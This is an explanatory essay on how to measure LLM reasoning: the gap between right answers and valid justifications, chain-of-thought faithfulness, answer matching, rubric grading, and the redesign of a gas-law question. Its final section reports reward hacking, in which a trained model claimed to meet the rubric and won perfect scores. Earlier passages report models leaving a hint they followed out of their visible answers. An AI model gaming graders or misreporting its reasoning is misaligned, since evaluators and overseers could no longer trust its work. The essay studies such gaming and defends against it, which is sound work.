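Justifying an answer is often harder than finding it. On IneqMath, GPT-4.1 chose "≤" correctly after testing a few values, which is more than a blind guess but less than a proof.

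*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar gap in a different task. Models did very well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but much worse when they had to justify the verdict in detail. The study also cites an analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a fully correct solution accompanied only 12.5% of o1's correct final answers, 14.3% of o3-mini's and none of DeepSeek-R1's. Models that relied on shortcuts could produce these figures, but so could models that had good evidence for their answers and couldn't turn it into a proof.

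### Six other explanations

At least six things besides luck could contribute to a fall, and each leads to a prediction that testers can check.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Option cues point to the answer | Answer accuracy drops, and the fall shrinks, when the options are removed |
| The model recalls the answer | Answer accuracy drops on new questions of equal difficulty |
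| A heuristic finds true answers without proof | Answer accuracy stays high on new questions but drops on ones designed to break the heuristic |
| The model omits steps it could supply | It fills the gaps when asked, and the fall shrinks if only false statements count |
| Justifying is an additional task | The fall grows with the number of explanations required |
| The grader makes mistakes | The fall changes when a better grader marks the same responses |

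*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* lists option cues and recall among the flaws of multiple-choice datasets, calling them shortcuts and leakage. However, neither seems to be the main cause of the fall on IneqMath, because the fall was even larger without options and the problems were newly written. Heuristics and omitted steps explain the fall better, since they match the two flaws that the graders found most often.

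Several of these causes can affect the same question, and a single pair of scores can't separate them. A fall from 80% to 35% would look the same whether the model recognised the answers or worked them out but explained them too briefly.

### Valid reasoning and faithful explanations

The fourth premise is that the written reasoning is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate faithfulness from other qualities that a good explanation might have. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision, even if it leaves out some internal calculations.

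Reasoning can be valid, faithful, both or neither. The gas question from the first section, where the correct answer is 327 °C, can illustrate all four cases.

| Case | What the model does | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and faithful | Converts to kelvin, doubles, converts back, and writes this down | Yes | Yes |
| Sound argument after a guess | Picks 327 °C because of an option cue, then writes the same derivation | Yes | No |
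| Faithful report of a bad method | Adds 300 degrees because of a false rule, and states the rule | No | Yes |
| Careless summary of sound working | Derives 327 °C correctly, then writes in its summary that 27 °C is 310 kelvin | No | No |

Under justified accuracy, a grader who sees only the final explanation would give credit to a model that guessed the answer and then wrote a valid derivation, but not to one that reasoned correctly and summarized its reasoning carelessly.

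Models sometimes describe a sound method that they didn't use. Barez and colleagues cite research that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, which recognised a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. That method is valid, but the description left out the lookup. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where a model settles on its answer before writing any reasoning.

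Models can also write down a mistake and then continue as if they hadn't. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter. The answer is correct, but the working doesn't show where the 13 came from. A strict grader would be right to reject this working, but that wouldn't show that the model couldn't calculate the side.

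Reasoning models create another problem for graders because they write long working before giving the user a shorter answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 such models questions from MMLU and GPQA with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion. In 10,506 cases, the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Only the working mentioned the hint in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Only the visible answer mentioned it in 0.5%.

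Young's study shows that the visible answer can leave out much of what the model wrote before it. But Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern", which may appear in long working for unrelated reasons. The study also covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a careless summary leaves out sound working.

### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

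In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran an early set of experiments on whether models depend on their written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four of their tests:

- asking for an answer without the reasoning
- inserting a mistake into the reasoning
- rewording the reasoning
- replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler

If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is removed or contains a mistake, it may not have needed that reasoning. Results of such tests varied across models and tasks. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why √144 is 12. The model still answered 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted.

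Even with such a result, the step may still have contributed to the original answer. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several internal routes to the same conclusion, and another can take over when one is blocked. Similarly, a person who remembers that √144 is 12 and also checks it by multiplying would give the same answer without the check.

How much the written reasoning matters seems to depend on how hard the question is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there.

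| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers used different kinds of corruption on GSM8K, but the same kinds on the other two benchmarks, so difficulty probably explains much of the gap between those two. When the model still answered correctly, it may have ignored the corrupted step or fixed it. The language model that classified these responses couldn't reliably distinguish ignoring the step from fixing it. The share it labelled as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions.

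Written reasoning can also help a model without being valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. The training solutions were all valid and had up to 15 operations each. On test problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid working, compared with 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

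About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or formatting mistakes. Nearly all of these used a wrong quantity somewhere, which doesn't change the answer if that quantity happens to equal the right one. For example, a model might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands when both are 21.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the opening 30% of sentences in every training solution. The resulting model began every solution with unreadable text, so none passed the check. It still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without working. Its justified accuracy would be zero, a fall of 75 points, even though it clearly wasn't just guessing. Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written working is invalid.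 They also warn against applying results from such small models directly to the most capable ones.

### Right answers and cited reasons in medicine

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested the faithfulness of six models on 150 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA. Each model chose one of five options, wrote out its reasoning and listed the clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers used three measures:

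- **Explanation stability** is how similar the model's reasoning is, on average, when it answers the same question ten times.
- **Causal faithfulness** is the share of cited concepts that change the answer when the researchers remove them from the question.
- **Perturbation stability** is how often the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

Bolla and colleagues found that only 23.3% of the concepts models cited changed the answer when removed. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones, a pattern they call the "correctness paradox". Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. The researchers conclude that accuracy and agreement between models are not enough to show that an explanation can be trusted.

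No clinician judged the reasoning, so these results don't show that the reasons were medically wrong. They are also weak evidence that the models didn't use the concepts they cited. If five findings point to the same disease, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis even if any one of them were missing. That doctor would score zero on causal faithfulness despite having used all five. Correct answers may score lower because they are more often supported by several findings.

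Answers can also change by chance, so the table compares how often removing a concept changed the answer with how often the answer varied when the researchers repeated the original question. That variation is calculated from the published consistency scores.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Answer varied on repetition | Answer changed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82% | 8% | 33% |
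| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 8% | 25% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 4% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 13% |

For OpenBioLLM, removing a concept had about the same effect as asking the same question again, but for MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1 it made a clear difference. The study doesn't subtract this chance variation, so a model with unstable answers can appear more faithful. This may also help explain the correctness paradox, if models are less consistent on questions they get wrong.

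Another problem appears in the study's worked example, where GPT-4o mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the syndrome itself and hypoparathyroidism among its reasons. The researchers counted both as causal because the answer changed after they were "removed". But both are conclusions the model drew. The case description as printed mentions neither, so there was nothing to remove.

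Other research doesn't show a consistent correctness paradox. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) used different measures of faithfulness, mostly on mathematics, and found no clear link between faithfulness and correctness that held across models and datasets.

### Sound reasoning with the wrong option

A model can also reason correctly and then choose the wrong option. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, tested five models on 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each problem had five options, the last being "Something else". A program scored the choices, and trained students checked the reasoning, accepting it only if every step was correct.

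The last column of the table shows the difference between the two scores. This difference is a minimum, because some correct choices may have come with faulty reasoning.

| Model | Correct option | Correct reasoning | Correct reasoning but wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 93.7% | at least 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.7% | 81.0% | at least 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 81.0% | at least 14.3% |
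| Gemma 7B | 54.3% | 54.9% | at least 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.7% | 47.0% | at least 35.3% |

Some models made mistakes when converting units or decimals to match an option. Others worked out an answer that wasn't listed, then recalculated repeatedly instead of choosing "Something else". When "Something else" was the correct option for every question, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the questions but chose that option on only 16.7%.

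GPT-4o had the opposite problem in that version of the test. It chose correctly on 97.7% of questions but reasoned correctly on 92.7%, so on at least 5% of questions it chose correctly despite faulty reasoning. This can happen because a model that reaches a wrong result that isn't on the list will also choose "Something else".

These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But the results show that answer accuracy can understate as well as overstate how often a model reasons correctly. Justified accuracy also misses cases where a model reasons correctly but gives the wrong answer.

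### What we can conclude from a fall

If a reliable grader scores the same responses with and without requiring valid reasoning, a large fall in the score shows that answer accuracy overstates how often the model gives a valid justification, by that grader's standard. This is true however the model reached its answers, and whether or not justifying is harder than answering. It is the conclusion that matters most to people who need the justification itself, such as a student learning a proof.

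Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a reasonable explanation can help a doctor check a diagnosis even if the model reached that diagnosis another way. They warn that people can also trust such an explanation too much, and that it can hide systematic errors in the method the model actually used.

A fall is much weaker evidence about how the model reached its answers. The share of correct answers that it reached through sound reasoning could be lower than its soundness rate if it writes good arguments for its guesses, or higher if it leaves out steps or summarises its working badly.

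Faulty written reasoning is better evidence of a faulty method when the problem is hard enough that the model needs its written steps, and when the error is in the argument for the answer itself. Testers can learn more by changing the question. If a model explains its answer to the gas question with the false rule about adding 300 degrees, testers could ask again with a gas that starts at 127 °C. A model that answers 427 °C is probably using the rule, and one that correctly answers 527 °C probably has a better method than the one it described.

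## Designing a benchmark that credits reasoning

Before choosing a format, a benchmark designer must decide what the score should measure. A program that chooses among candidate answers needs a model that can pick the right one. Someone who wants to know a boiling point needs a model that can produce the answer, and a student learning a proof needs one that can justify it.

| Claim about the model | Format | Cost | Main weakness |
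|---|---|---|---|
| It can pick the right answer from a list | Multiple choice | A few lines of code | Option cues and elimination raise the score |
| It can produce the answer | Free response, compared with a reference answer | One short model call per response, and many unusable questions | Ignores the reasoning |
| Its open working leads to the answer | Working first, options afterwards | A second model call per response | Faulty working can still lead to the right option |
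| It can defend the answer | Written reasoning, graded with a rubric | Expert time to write rubrics and check the grader | Grader errors, which models can learn to exploit |

### The case for multiple choice

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) defend multiple-choice testing in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*. They turned the free-response word problems in GSM8K into multiple-choice questions, using wrong answers from 60 open models as distractors. Testing Qwen1.5-32B took 7 hours on the original problems and 13 minutes on the four-option version. Models' scores on the two versions had an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.71 when the distractors were random numbers near the correct answer. Changing the distractors and the order of the options typically moved a model's score by about a point.

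This is good evidence that multiple choice can rank models efficiently on short problems. But both versions score only the final answer, so it doesn't show that the format measures reasoning. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two versions give similar scores, since a format that added 20 points to every model's score would still correlate perfectly with the original.

Multiple-choice testing saves time because the evaluator can simply read off the letter the model rates most probable. That saving can disappear when models write out their working. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. The models often solved the problem first, then went through the options one by one if their answer wasn't listed.

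The correlation may not hold for longer answers, either. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, found a relatively low correlation between multiple-choice and long-form answers to the same questions. A rough measure is still useful when developers only need to know whether training is on track, which is the use Fraunhofer IIS proposes in *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*.

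### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues recommend a method called answer matching, which has four steps:

1. Remove questions that are unclear without their options or have several correct answers.
2. Give the model each remaining question without options, and let it answer in its own words.
3. Give a second model the question, the response and the reference answer.
4. Ask the second model whether the response means the same as the reference. If it does, the response earns the point.

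The second model only has to compare two answers, not solve the problem. To measure how much this helps, the researchers used several methods to grade Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They then measured how well each method's grades agreed with those of a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equal. They report agreement as Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree.

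| Method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

About half of the answers were correct, so a π of 0.98 means the two graders agreed on roughly 99% of them, and 0.72 means roughly 86%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given a reference answer did better than one with 671 billion that wasn't.

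Judging each option separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%, but the two methods often gave credit for different questions. A benchmark can therefore produce a plausible average score while misidentifying which problems a model can solve.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, which a program can't check, so people graded the responses. Recent models used for answer matching agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice. The main drawback is that the filter in step 1 removed more than half of the questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those that remained. Rewriting questions, as ReVeL does, can save some that would otherwise be removed.

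A model might also produce answers that fool the matching model. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told models to pad their answers, list several answers when unsure, or mix the correct answer with conflicting ones. These tricks generally failed, especially when the matching model had to mark each answer "correct" or "incorrect" and could not give partial credit.

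However, answer matching doesn't check the reasoning, so the false rule about adding 300 degrees would still earn the point on the gas question.

### Working first, options afterwards

*Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (Yan, Sawada and Goyal, 2025) presents a method that uses the written working without anyone judging its quality. The model first sees the question without its options and writes an open response, which must not repeat the question. Then a second model, or the same one again, sees only that response and the options, and is told to pick the option that best fits the response, not to solve the problem. A program compares the chosen letter with the answer key.

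This goes further than the options-after format that Raman and colleagues tested. The question is no longer visible when the options appear, so the model can't start again and work backwards from them.

The method raised some scores and lowered others. When each model did its own matching on GPQA Diamond, Phi-4 fell from 58.1% to 51.5%, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.7% to 31.8%. Yan and colleagues attribute such gains to better reasoning and fewer formatting failures. Formatting probably mattered for Llama, whose original score was below the 25% expected from guessing.

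In an earlier version of the study, the researchers compared this matching step with an ordinary grader, using expert-written explanations for GPQA questions that were all correct by design. Six models used as graders, each given the correct answer, accepted between 66% and 97% of the explanations. When the same models had to pick the right option based on an explanation, they succeeded for 96% to 99% of the explanations.

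That test shows only how the method treats good explanations, not how often a bad one leads to the right option, which can happen in at least two ways. On the algebra question in an earlier section, if a solver wrongly arrived at 4.27, the second model would probably match it with 6, the nearest option, which is correct. Allowing the second model to answer "no option fits" would prevent this. The 300-degree rule is harder to catch because it leads to exactly 327 °C, and the method checks only the answer that the working leads to, not whether each step is valid.

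The stricter version for mathematics problems replaces the numbers with variables and requires a general formula, which is run as code. For the gas question, the false rule would give *t* + 300 instead of 2(*t* + 273) − 273, and trying a second starting temperature would expose the error. This test works only when a formula can express the whole solution.

### Grading the reasoning with a rubric

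A grader has to read a model's reasoning to judge whether the model can defend its answers. A rubric lists what the grader should look for and what earns credit. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading in law, concludes that using a rubric written for the specific task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else.

The reference answer may be the most important part of a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive graders mark answers to Taiwanese exam questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with only the official reference answer. Without that answer, agreement fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. The comparison covers only 12 questions, and no person marked the answers.

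To judge reasoning, a grader needs a reference that includes a worked solution and a list of likely errors as well as the final answer. Tests by Sun and colleagues showed that a correct final answer makes graders more likely to overlook a broken argument.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that three stronger models unanimously denied. A language model sorted these mistakes into three kinds. The last column of the table lists suggested ways to write criteria that make each kind less likely.

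| Grader's mistake | Share of cases | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what the criterion requires | 36% | Put one requirement in each criterion |
| Credits something the response never stated | 35% | Make the grader quote the supporting text |
| Accepts a related but different claim | 29% | State the exact claim and list near misses |

A rubric also has to define which mistakes are serious, because graders can disagree. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model's grading with that of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. On one later part of a problem, the two groups of assistants agreed 93% of the time, but the model agreed with each group only 33% of the time. It often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the assistants did, and it required more explicit reasoning.

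Hard proofs may need several grades each. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that a single run of one grader had a correlation of 0.56 with human marks on 90 proofs, while the average of five runs reached 0.73. Combining different graders raised the correlation above 0.8. Grades from two versions of Gemini differed by 0.34 points out of 7 on the same proofs, so comparing models fairly requires using the same graders for all of them.

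Agreement on averages can hide errors in individual grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with experts' marks at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of proof problems. The paper still recommends that people check individual results.

Separate marks for the answer and the reasoning make a score easier to interpret. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems. When the prompt asked for an explanation, 62.2% of the answers were correct and 57.9% of the responses had correct reasoning, so justified accuracy, the share of responses with both, was at most 57.9%. A third mark recorded whether the answer followed from the reasoning shown, which it did in 85.9% of responses. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 55.2% of the answers were correct. Comparing the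 57.9% with this figure instead of with the 62.2% would have shown a rise and hidden the drop.

### How far to reform

*Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, the study that found falls of 10 to 45 points, recommends that all multiple-choice benchmarks grade explanations as a standard component.

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber also want models to construct and explain their answers, but they would keep multiple choice for some purposes, such as testing whether a model can compare given answers. They estimate that only about 7% of users' requests to ChatGPT ask for this kind of judgment, whereas 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple-choice. Where the format stays, they propose several repairs from educational testing:

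- Follow a checklist for writing questions, and have the same person or model write all the options.
- Add contrast sets, which are pairs of similar questions with different answers.
- Deduct points for wrong answers and let models abstain.
- Use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty, to find questions that weak models answer better than strong ones. These often contain mistakes.

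With *k* options, deducting 1/(*k* − 1) points for each wrong answer (a third of a point for four options) makes a blind guess worth zero on average. A model can still gain points on average by ruling out some options and guessing among the rest.

Model rankings can change with the scoring method. They did on IneqMath, and Chandak and colleagues also found that rankings changed when they replaced multiple choice with answer matching. The defence by Zhang and colleagues is therefore not enough. Multiple choice is a poor basis for claims about which model reasons best, even if it is good enough for checking progress during training.

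Grading every explanation in every benchmark is unnecessary. A test of whether a model recognises drug names gains little from explanations. Even where reasoning matters, grading a random sample may be enough. If 75% of a model's correct answers have valid reasoning, grading a random 300 of them estimates that share to within about 5 percentage points.

### Repairing one question

The gas question from the first section shows how these repairs work. A gas at 27 °C is heated in a sealed tank until its pressure doubles, and the options for its final temperature are 13.5 °C, 54 °C, 327 °C and 600 °C.

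The question has three weaknesses. Heating can't cool the gas, so 13.5 °C is a wasted option. The correct answer, 327, is the only option that differs by 273 from two others, 54 and 600, so it stands out to anyone who can convert between Celsius and kelvin. A solver can also get 327 by a wrong method, doubling 27 and then adding 273. This happens whenever the pressure doubles, because 2(*t* + 273) − 273 equals 2*t* + 273.

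Here is a repaired version.

> A rigid, sealed tank holds an ideal gas at 51 °C. A heater warms the gas until its pressure has risen by a third. What is the temperature of the gas now, in degrees Celsius?
>
> A) 68 °C
> B) 159 °C
> C) 341 °C
> D) 432 °C

The gas starts at 324 kelvin and ends at 432, which is 159 °C. Someone who raises the Celsius figure by a third chooses A, someone who then adds 273 chooses C, and someone who forgets to convert back from kelvin chooses D. All four options are above 51 °C. Two pairs of options now differ by 273, and no option belongs to both pairs. The question also makes sense without its options, so it can be used in free-response form.

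**The options-only test.** The designer gives several strong models the options in random order, without the question. Suppose five models try each set of options 20 times and choose correctly 83 times out of 100 with the original options and 46 times with the new ones. The new options give away less, but 46% is still well above chance. A model may have guessed that one distractor is the correct answer in kelvin, which leaves only 68 and 159. Removing this cue while keeping distractors that catch real mistakes is hard, so the designer might keep the question and use the free-response version to measure how much the options help.

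One question isn't enough to reveal patterns across a whole benchmark. If the second-lowest number were the correct answer to every temperature question, a model trained on the options alone would soon learn to choose it.

**The rubric.** Each criterion contains one requirement, and the grader has to quote the text that meets it.

| Criterion | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uses the correct law | Absolute temperature is proportional to pressure at constant volume, in words or as an equation | Proportional to Celsius temperature, or a fixed rise for every gas |
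| 2. Converts the starting temperature | 324 K or 324.15 K | No conversion, or a wrong one |
| 3. Derives the change | 432 K, or a rise of 108 degrees calculated from 324 K | A number with no derivation |
| 4. States the final answer | 159 °C, or 159.05 °C | Any other temperature |

To pass, a response must meet all four criteria, though it may skip simple arithmetic. If it contains a false remark that doesn't affect the argument, the grader records the error but doesn't fail the response for it.

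**Two sample answers.** Both choose B.

> **Answer 1.** At constant volume, absolute temperature is proportional to pressure, so it also rises by a third. The gas starts at 324 K, so it warms by 324 / 3 = 108 K and ends at 51 + 108 = 159 °C.

> **Answer 2.** Raising the pressure of a gas by a third raises its temperature by 108 degrees. It ends at 51 + 108 = 159 °C.

Answer 1 meets all four criteria, although it does not mention 432 K. A rubric that required that number would reject a valid solution. Answer 2 meets only the fourth criterion. It treats the 108-degree rise as a general rule, but the rule holds only for a gas that starts at 51 °C. Both answers end with the same calculation, so answer matching and an arithmetic check would each pass both. Both count towards answer accuracy, but only Answer 1 counts towards justified accuracy.

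### A score report

A single percentage can't show why a score falls. The table gives invented results for one model on a benchmark of 400 four-option questions. Physics graduates answered 200 of the questions under the same instructions and rubric.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy, with options | 82.0% | 78–85% |
| Justified accuracy, with options | 61.0% | 56–66% |
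| Fall | 21.0 points | 17–25 points |
| Justified accuracy, corrected for grader error | 58.7% | 52–66% |
| Options-only accuracy (chance is 25%) | 37.0% | 32–42% |
| Free-response answer accuracy | 68.0% | 63–72% |
| Free-response justified accuracy | 57.5% | 53–62% |
| Grader: sound reasoning passed | 96 of 100 | 90–98% |
| Grader: unsound reasoning caught | 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| Human answer accuracy | 74.0% | 68–80% |
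| Human justified accuracy | 66.0% | 59–72% |

The model beats the graduates on answers but may well be worse at justifying them. Its soundness rate is 74%, compared with 89% for the graduates. Requiring a justification lowered the graduates' score by 8 points and the model's by 21.

Blind guessing explains at most 6 points of the 21-point fall. Without answer options, the fall is only 10.5 points, which suggests that the options account for about half of the original fall. The corrected score is slightly lower than the measured one because the grader misses a fifth of the unsound reasoning. The corrected score also has a wider interval because the grader's error rates are estimates.

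The drop in accuracy is the share of questions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, so it has its own interval. Subtracting the ends of the other two intervals would make the drop look much less certain than it is.

These intervals treat every response as independent, so they would be too narrow if one graduate answered many questions or if several questions came from one template. Lin dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual grades, and Akimitsu's error estimates allow for responses that share a problem or a model.

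Researchers should estimate the grader's error rates from responses that people have labelled. For *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and model reasoning, five people independently marked a set of sample answers, and their agreement with one another set the standard for judging the automatic grader. People should also check some of the grades on human answers, since the grader's accuracy may differ between human and model answers.

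Lin also had the graders mark a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99%. A grader can pass both checks and still ignore the reasoning, so a reasoning benchmark should also test graders on a sheet of correct answers with invalid arguments.

### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

Models trained to score well on graded explanations may learn to convince the grader instead of reasoning better. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw this in *OPD Before RL* when they trained small models on science questions and used a language model to award points from a rubric.

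One question required the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. A trained model's response included statements that it covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It received a perfect score. A response from a differently trained model, which did set out part of the mathematics, scored 0.648.

By that stage, 75% of the first model's responses contained phrases of this kind. The researchers then told the same grader to give no credit for such claims and had it regrade both models' responses. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other model had first learned to match a larger model's word choices while writing its own responses, and its score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Training on a rubric therefore doesn't always produce empty claims.

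Better graders reduce the problem but don't solve it. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the grader used in training marked as newly satisfied. With GPT-4o mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of these criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the stronger grader, judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the model's responses from before training. The later responses were more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

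Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber cite research in which models' explanations, when wrong, misled human users as well. They suggest this happens because developers train models on users' preferences, which don't always favor accuracy.

There are several defences against manipulation. Wang and colleagues made their final grader quote the text that earned each point, then checked that the quotation appeared in the response. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins, and describes another method that hides a random part of the rubric at each training step. Benchmark designers can also keep their rubrics private and use different graders from the ones developers train against. None of these defences is guaranteed to work, and *SoK* concludes that no rubric-based grader is yet robust to manipulation.

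Contrast sets check a model's reasoning without depending on how convincing its explanation is. A model that uses the 108-degree rule will get the wrong answer when the repaired gas question has a different starting temperature, even if its explanation is persuasive.
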